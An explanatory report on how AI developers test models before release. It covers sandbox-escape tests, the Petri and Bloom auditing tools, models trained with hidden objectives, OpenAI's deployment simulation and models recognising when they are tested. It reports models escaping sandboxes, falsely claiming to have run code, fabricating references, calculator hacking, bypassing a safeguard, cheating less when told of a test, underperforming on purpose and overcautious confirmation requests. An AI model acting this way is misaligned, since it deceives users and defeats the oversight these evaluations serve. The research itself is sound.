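The most recent models are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a targeted test for this kind of fault. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and gave models more than 1,800 scenarios inside it, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

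These rates don't predict how often a model would break out in ordinary use, where tasks rarely require it. As a comparison, they are much easier to interpret than an audit's average score for misaligned behaviour, because the model has the same incentive to break out in every scenario. An exploratory audit is better for discovering that a model might break out at all. Mythos 5.2 more often said that it suspected a test than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The company therefore draws on several sources of evidence, including monitoring during training, transcripts from internal use, external testing and study of the model's internals.

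### Petri and Bloom

Other researchers can run their own audits with Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic released in October 2025. It has the same three roles of auditor, target and judge. The user writes starting instructions in ordinary language and chooses a model for each role. Anthropic first demonstrated Petri with 111 instructions on 14 models from several developers.

In one of its pilot studies, on whistleblowing, models sometimes tried to report a fictional company even when its supposed misconduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A high whistleblowing score could therefore partly reflect a model's response to the story's dramatic structure, and a developer would have to read the transcripts to find out. A hands-on tester who had invented the sugar story would notice immediately that the report was unwarranted.

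Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, generates scenarios to test for a single behaviour that the user describes, whereas Petri has the user supply the scenarios and its judge looks for many behaviours in each. Bloom first analyses what the description means and why the behaviour matters, then proposes situations that might bring it out, runs them in parallel, and scores the results. Its main output is the share of conversations in which the behaviour clearly appears.

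Anthropic tested Bloom on models that it had deliberately given odd habits, comparing each with an ordinary model. Bloom told them apart for nine of ten habits. The tenth was self-promotion, and people who read the conversations found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often.

A developer could use Petri first and then Bloom. Petri might show that a chatbot invents references when a simulated student is anxious about a deadline, and Bloom could then measure how often this happens with several hundred such students. That rate would not be the rate in ordinary use, because Bloom chooses situations likely to bring out the behaviour.

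### The o3 study began with people

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory that also makes Docent, tested a version of OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues report that the model often claimed to have done things it couldn't do. It told users it had run code, though it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it said it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. In another it gave a large number as prime, though the number was divisible by 3, and when challenged it blamed a copying error.

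People first found the model making these claims by talking to it and pressing it on its answers. The researchers then built an investigator from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to elicit such claims in many more conversations, and used classifiers and Docent to sort the results. When they compared models this way, they found that OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than its other models.

Human testers first suspected the behaviour, and the automated investigator then showed that it wasn't a fluke. The study gives no evidence either way on whether the investigator would have found the behaviour unprompted, because nobody ran one on o3 without telling it what to look for. To judge that, Transluce would have had to run the human and automated searches separately on the same model.

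Anthropic came closer later that year, when it used its auditor on OpenAI's models. It found none of them egregiously misaligned but was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3. A reader might conclude from this result alone that o3 was the most trustworthy of the group, and from Transluce's study that it was the least. Both studies could be right, because they examined different faults and perhaps different versions of o3.

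Anthropic also describes the automated audit as the most labour-intensive part of that assessment, so it evidently still required a lot of human work even though software held the conversations.

### Models with a known secret

Nobody can say what an audit of an ordinary model missed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a model to have a hidden objective that they already knew. The model pursued whatever it believed reward models score highly, including their supposed errors. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, so the model added chocolate even to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

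Four teams then investigated without knowing the objective.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| **1, 2 and 3** | The model's weights and training data, as well as conversation | Yes, all three |
| **4** | Conversation only, through the API | No |

The successful teams combined probing with searches of the training data and analysis of the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and it failed. That is weak evidence that conversation can't uncover this kind of objective, because one failure would be unsurprising even if half of such teams succeeded. The failure still matters because most outside testers of commercial models have the fourth team's access, or less.

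Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues then built three software agents for the problem in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). The first investigated the same kind of secret with interpretability tools as well as conversation, and it identified the objective in 13% of its runs. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many runs. The second agent wrote tests for a stated behaviour, and 88% of the time its tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The third explored broadly, as the Claude 4 audit had, and found seven of ten planted quirks.

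Software therefore did best when somebody had already said what to look for, and worst when it had to discover and explain an unknown objective. The human teams with full access did better than a single run of the first agent, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because each team had several people working for a long time, while an agent run costs little and a developer can repeat it. The pooled figure is more relevant, but it is still below one half. Ten quirks are too few to estimate the third agent's detection rate precisely, since seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

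*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to the user, opposing AI regulation, or secret loyalty to a country. None of the models discloses its behaviour when asked directly. The researchers gave an investigating agent different sets of tools and compared how often it succeeded. The most useful tools had another model generate a wide variety of prompts for the target. Methods that read a model's internals sometimes helped. Several tools that worked well when tested alone did little for the agent, which apparently failed to use them or to draw the right conclusions from their output. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

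That last result limits what these experiments can show about faults that arise by accident. A planted habit has one cause, which the researchers can state in a sentence, whereas GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 came from several small changes at once. A natural fault could be easier to find than a planted one, since nobody trained the model to hide it, but an auditor may also fail to recognise it as a fault.

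### Who decides what to look for

Critics of automated audits can point out that people have already done much of the thinking before the auditor starts. Anthropic's 2025 audit explored 207 situations that its staff had chosen as worth exploring, and the experiments on red-teaming instructions show how much the wording alone can change the results. The company's main response has been to increase the number of scenarios to about 1,600 and to take some from real sessions. This helps more with situations that have already come up within the company than with those that only customers encounter.

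Another worry is that the auditor, the target and the judge are often related models. For Opus 5, Anthropic used two Claude models as auditors and Mythos 5 as the judge. Mythos 5 later went outside its own sandbox in 39% of the test scenarios. It could still recognise that behaviour in other models and wouldn't necessarily be lenient about it, but Anthropic would want to check.

A second judge helps less when it shares the first judge's blind spots. Suppose one judge overlooks 30% of the conversations in which a certain fault occurs. If a second judge also overlooks 30%, independently of the first, together they miss only 9%. If the second judge overlooks exactly the same conversations, they still miss 30%, and their perfect agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

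Anthropic anticipated this in 2025 and regularly tried several models as the auditor, but it published scores from only one. It has also had people read transcripts, including hundreds for Opus 5, and brought in the UK's AI Security Institute to run its own tests. People add more than a judge model from another company does, because that model may have learned from much the same text. With Petri, anyone can use a judge from a different developer and see whether the scores change. If they do, a person still has to read the disputed conversations to decide which judge is right.

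Training on the audit itself could also inflate the scores. Anthropic used a small number of prompts from its 2025 audit conversations in reinforcement learning, to reduce faults it had seen early on. It argued that this had little effect on the final scores because the auditor adapts to the target's behavior, and it added new instructions on the same faults as a precaution. For Opus 5, Anthropic says its evaluations share no tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with the training, except where clearly marked. This separation is the stronger safeguard, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of it.

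Anthropic accepts that scores depend on the scenarios, but says that comparisons between models remain useful. This is true when one model does better in every kind of scenario. Otherwise, the mix of scenarios can determine which model looks safer. Suppose model A gets an average score for bad behaviour of 6 in scenarios about misuse and 2 in routine ones, while model B gets 4 and 3. With equal numbers of both kinds, A averages 4.0 and B 3.5, so B looks safer. If only a tenth of the scenarios concern misuse, A averages 2.4 and B 3.1, so A looks safer. Anthropic publishes separate scores for each dimension, which makes such a reversal easier to spot, but separate scores for each kind of scenario would be better still.

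For the most serious faults, the choice of scenarios matters even more than these averages suggest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a review of the risks from all its models, lists as a limitation that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts, where it could be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. For example, if a model misbehaved only when reviewing its successor's code, an auditor that had not been told to request such a review would give it excellent scores.

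## Do pre-release checks predict what users meet after release?

An automated audit may show that a chatbot invents references when a simulated student panics about a deadline, but it can't show how many real students will get invented references. Red-teaming has the same limit, because both methods look for faults in situations chosen to expose them. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for estimating such figures before a launch, called deployment simulation. Its researchers replay the openings of real conversations to a new model, count the faults in its replies, and compare the count with real use after the model is released. Like an A/B test, deployment simulation uses real prompts, but no user sees the new model's replies, and the researchers count faults instead of votes.

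### One conversation, from sampling to release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues divide the method into five steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Suppose that in January 2026 a student asks ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, how farmers drained the fields of a small rural parish. It explains, and she asks for three papers on the subject. GPT-5.2 replies that it knows of only one, and the conversation continues for another ten minutes.

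1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations, after software has removed identifying details. One of them is the student's request for three papers. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to that message and discards the rest, including GPT-5.2's honest reply.
2. GPT-5.4, the model due for release, writes a new reply. It lists three papers, although its private reasoning notes that the third doesn't exist.
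3. An automated audit searches all the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track. OpenAI already tracks fabricated facts, so this reply adds nothing to the list.
4. OpenAI fixes the instructions for a model grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and the grader labels the last reply in every conversation. The student's conversation counts as one case of fabricated facts. In the actual study, 127 of every 100,000 simulated replies got this label, and that rate was the forecast.
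5. After the launch, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4. The student's old conversation plays no further part, because the check compares two rates. The real rate was 322 per 100,000, two and a half times the forecast.

The grader for fabricated facts reads the model's reasoning and counts a reply only if the reasoning contradicts it. If GPT-5.4 had invented the third paper without such a contradiction in its reasoning, the reply would have passed.

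The simulation also stops after one reply, whereas a real student might have pressed GPT-5.4 about the third paper. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### What OpenAI tested

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, Enterprise customers, the API and Codex.

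They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or effects on the user, such as help with violence or encouragement of emotional reliance. The other nine include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. Sycophancy isn't among the 20. The closest categories are emotional reliance and a mental-health category for replies that reinforce delusions, which both resemble the complaints about GPT-4o.

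For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the launch. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the launch but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results from real use. OpenAI therefore made the main forecasts without knowing the outcome, but not entirely before release.

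The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover nine kinds of harmful content, and OpenAI uses them in its launch decisions. The second method assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

### Predicting whether a fault will become more common

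The simulation and the difficult prompts could each predict a rise or a fall in 27 cases, one for each of nine kinds of content at each of three launches. In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, on which every model had a perfect score, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven, a much smaller gap. But a test that can't distinguish between models is a real weakness in a launch decision, and the simulation correctly predicted all three changes in extremist content.

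Only four of the 13 cases are blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and the difficult prompts predicted two. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation predicted eight correctly and the difficult prompts predicted nine, so neither did much better than a coin toss.

### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its rate forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

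That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some faults are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing would change. The study's main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat that assumption, which is a harder test.

The researchers scored each forecast $p$ by how improbable it made the observed result, $K$ faulty replies out of $N$:

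$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big]$$

The simulation scored better (lower) than the no-change assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse, so the hypothesis failed ($p = 0.66$). The study found no evidence of an advantage on the measure that the researchers had chosen in advance, but it also didn't show that the simulation is worse than assuming no change.

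The table shows three of the better forecasts and three of the worst, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
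| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted it almost exactly. Under the scoring rule, the gain from this forecast nearly cancelled the loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference in score. The rule gives common faults the most weight, so it penalized the simulation more for a 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts than for a 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

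The simulation's error on emotional reliance also matters, because emotional reliance is one of the two behaviours closest to GPT-4o's failure. The simulation predicted a slight fall, but the rate rose by a factor of 2.5.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on larger changes, which matter more. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer than the no-change assumption in eight. Among the nine that changed less, it came closer in three. However, a developer can't group misbehaviours this way before a launch, because it knows only which changes the simulation predicts. The simulation predicted that eight kinds of misbehaviour would rise or fall by a factor of at least 1.5 from GPT-5.2's real rate, and only five moved in the predicted direction. The other three, harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking,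 became more common although the simulation had predicted a fall.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would predict rates better than the difficult prompts would. In the blind forecasts, it did for eight of nine kinds of content ($p = 0.006$). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look like worse predictors than they were, and correcting it reduced the count to six of nine ($p = 0.047$). They say this result no longer counts as confirmation. The forecasts from 6 March, the only ones made before the launch, didn't significantly beat either of the simpler methods.

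### Calculator hacking

Suppose a user asks for the monthly payment on a loan. The model types the calculation into its web browser tool, then presents the result as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, presumably because an answer that seems to come from a search can earn undeserved credit. The result may well be right, but the response misleads the user about where it came from.

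Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reports that it was the most frequent form of misalignment it measured in these four models. The researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's launch by having it write new replies in old GPT-5 conversations, then ran their automated audit on those replies. They conclude that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. This is plausible, and it shows an advantage over a test suite, because nobody had to think of the fault first. A replay can also reveal faults that never occurred in the original conversations, since the new model writes the replies.

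But this is only one fault, and a fairly common one. The researchers also knew what they hoped the audit would find. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence of how sensitive the method is.

The same fault then produced their largest error with GPT-5.4. They forecast that it would occur 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but it occurred 35.2 times. A developer relying on this forecast would have thought the problem nearly solved. A method can therefore be good enough to discover a behaviour and still give a badly wrong estimate of how often it will happen.

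### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT actually runs. To separate the two, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 using conversations from its own period of use. If $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ is the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to old GPT-5.2 conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ the rate when it replies to its own, and $r(5.4)$ the real rate, then

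$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right is the error from outdated conversations, and the second is the error from an unrealistic simulation. These errors can cancel, so if old conversations halved the rate and the simulation doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right.

The worst forecasts, including the one for calculator hacking, were wrong mostly because the simulation was not realistic enough. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated the replies with different software than ChatGPT runs on, and they say they have since fixed this. The fix is encouraging but still needs to be tested on a later launch.

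Conversations also change over time. Rates often varied more from week to week while a single model was deployed than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues had used conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

A replay also cannot count faults that are too rare for its sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. The limit for ruling out new kinds of misbehaviour is higher. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds, and the researchers conclude that none occurred more than about three times in 100,000 replies. This relies on the strong assumption that the automated audit never overlooks a new fault that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

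### Forecasts by outsiders

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations to each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would show more of a given misbehaviour were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than guessing but a weak basis for calling one model safer than another.

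Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be chance. So an outside group could find out roughly which faults are common. But WildChat may suit OpenAI's models particularly well, because its conversations come from earlier versions of the same product.

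### Replaying the work of a coding agent

An agent's work is harder to replay than a conversation because it may involve hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on the state of files and networks at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the check is meant to prevent. In a second experiment, OpenAI had another language model simulate the results of the tool calls, using 120,000 sessions in which its employees had worked with GPT-5.4 in Codex.

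At first, when GPT-5.4 was shown a real session and a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

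OpenAI has continued to use the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to bypass a safeguard called Auto-Review in 5% of cases and Astra in none. These results are also forecasts, so their value depends on whether OpenAI finds similar rates in Astra's real work.

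### Can a model tell a test from real use?

Even a well-chosen prompt gives a misleading result if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. They also used one monitor to find places where the model's reasoning stated that its alignment was being tested, and another to find *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how others oversee or grade the model.

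| Measure | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

The replayed conversations are close to real use on all three measures, while the traditional tests are far from it. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". But a model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test, although the separate copy classified every example as a test of some kind.

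The 26.8% for scheming comes almost entirely from one test about sabotaging safety research, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 43.7%. In eight of the other fourteen scheming tests, the model never mentioned a test of its alignment.

The comparison also favours replay somewhat, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. In a real forecast, an older model would have written those replies, and the new model might detect the difference in style.

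Later models recognise tests more often. Fortune (2025) reported in October that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected it was being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

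Because a model can suspect a test without saying so, Anthropic now also examines its internal activity. An AI investigator does this for each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% isn't comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 13%, which is based on what the model said.

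### Does it behave better when it suspects a test?

cheema objects that Anthropic's figures don't reveal whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. To find out, researchers have to change the awareness and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research edited o3's reasoning to test how thoughts about being tested affected its behavior. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule, became more frequent when the researchers removed the thought that this was a test and less frequent when they added it. They had just trained o3 against such actions, which reduced them from 13.0% to 0.4% of cases but also made the model mention tests more often. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

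In February 2026 Anthropic inhibited Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of evaluation awareness and repeated its automated audit, along with tests of deception and sycophancy. Inhibiting one of these representations moderately increased misaligned behaviour, according to a system card passage that Ivanov quoted on a web forum. Altering a model's internal activity can also change its behaviour for unrelated reasons, so the size of the increase may not reflect how much misaligned behaviour evaluation awareness had masked. In the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic saw "concerning hints" of awareness but only modest effects on behaviour.

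A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a low cheating rate in an obvious test is much weaker evidence about Fable 5.2 than about Fable 5.1.

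Awareness of being tested has so far made models look safer than they are, but in November 2026 OpenAI found the opposite. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of whether six models respect warnings, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test with similar situations in real Codex sessions. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and only 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

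The model's behavior apparently depended on what it took the test to be measuring. When it correctly inferred that the test measured whether it respected warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time. When it took the test to measure resistance to malicious instructions planted in its material, the rate was 22.8%. A model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's trick will ignore it, which would be the right response to an actual trick. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and a model that infers the purpose correctly may differ in other ways from one that doesn't.

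A developer therefore can't correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount for awareness, because even the direction of the error varies. The scores are still somewhat useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use.

Test results are harder to interpret when the test finds no problems. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which models worked as research agents inside an AI company. None of the four Claude models tested sabotaged the research unprompted. But all four could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked, and the institute says it can't rule out that this is why they behaved well.

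According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can detect, and that a model could deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities. The company wants more realistic test scenarios, as well as evidence that doesn't depend on realism, such as monitoring of models in use.

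### Replay and the next models

In June, OpenAI presented replay as a way to avoid most of the clues that let a model recognize a test. By December, it was warning that a capable model may still detect a replay from inconsistencies in the simulated tool results. The good figures for GPT-5.2 come from ordinary chats with a model now several versions old, so they don't show that GPT-6 Astra would be equally unlikely to recognize a replayed long coding session as a test.

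Replay also depends on graders that read the model's reasoning, which is becoming less informative. OpenAI says in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer reports that Astra mentions evaluation awareness much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes down less of its reasoning overall, so the true rate of evaluation awareness may be higher still.

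This could make a forecast look accurate when it is too low. If GPT-5.4 had invented the student's third paper but left no trace of this in its reasoning, the count of fabricated facts would have fallen by one, though the student would have been no better off. The same change in reasoning would lower the count in real use, so the two figures could still agree. Counts of actions such as getting round a safeguard are less affected, because a grader can see those actions in the record of what the model did.

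### Are human testers' chats harder to recognise?

A person who chats with a model about her own work may give it fewer clues that it is being tested than a test suite or an auditor with an elaborate story would. If so, hands-on probing would have an advantage that its usual defenders don't mention. Nobody appears to have measured this. Williams and colleagues excluded employees' conversations, the obvious source of examples, from the ChatGPT data.

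The nearest evidence is that the copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Williams and colleagues say that, anecdotally, many of these came from users who were informally testing the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments. GPT-5.2 can evidently recognise at least some hands-on probing, but how often it does so is unclear, because nobody knows how many testers' conversations were among the 94.62% it classified as ordinary use.

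Whether a model suspects a test probably depends on how people test it. Someone who sends a favourite riddle to every new model, or states an opinion and then its opposite, gives the model good reason to be suspicious. Fortune reports that when an auditor kept changing its political views, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that the auditor was probably checking "if I'll just validate whatever you say". A human tester who did the same would presumably have got a similar reply. An employee who uses the model for a week to do her job, and notices faults along the way, gives it little reason to suspect a test.

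A developer could find out with fairly little effort whether a model can tell tests from ordinary use. It would collect conversations on similar subjects from its hands-on testers, ordinary users and automated auditors, remove the labels, and ask a model to identify the tests. It should also compare how often the tested model says, without being asked, that it might be in a test, since that is closer to what could affect its behaviour.

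### What replay leaves to red teams

Suppose one conversation in ten million leads a model to give dangerous help with a weapon. A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a case. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, much like the methods for rare failures described earlier. But this works only if the old conversations contain something that would provoke the failure. A red-teamer can instead write the request herself and keep adapting it until the model complies or she runs out of time.

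The sample also excludes Temporary Chats and conversations from users who refused OpenAI permission to use their data. Somebody planning a crime has good reason to choose either option, so the sample may contain too few of the worst requests. Replaying one reply won't show how the conversation would continue. The user may have given up when the old model refused at once, but partial help from a new model could lead to a longer and more dangerous conversation.

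OpenAI still relies on red-teaming for this reason. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports results on difficult real prompts and on requests from human red-teamers. Such results have the opposite weakness. Anthropic points out that an alarming audit transcript changes the estimate of real risk only if a similar situation could plausibly arise in use and the model would behave the same way there.

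Replay can miss faults that arise from new uses, even when those faults are common. If a model can work alone for days and its predecessor could manage only an hour, no old session shows what happens on the second day. OpenAI had this problem with a long-running model it used internally. After a series of incidents, it paused that use, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and added monitoring of whole sessions instead of single actions. It found that models that improved on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI can now replay sessions from that model to test its successor, but it had no such sessions before it started using the model.
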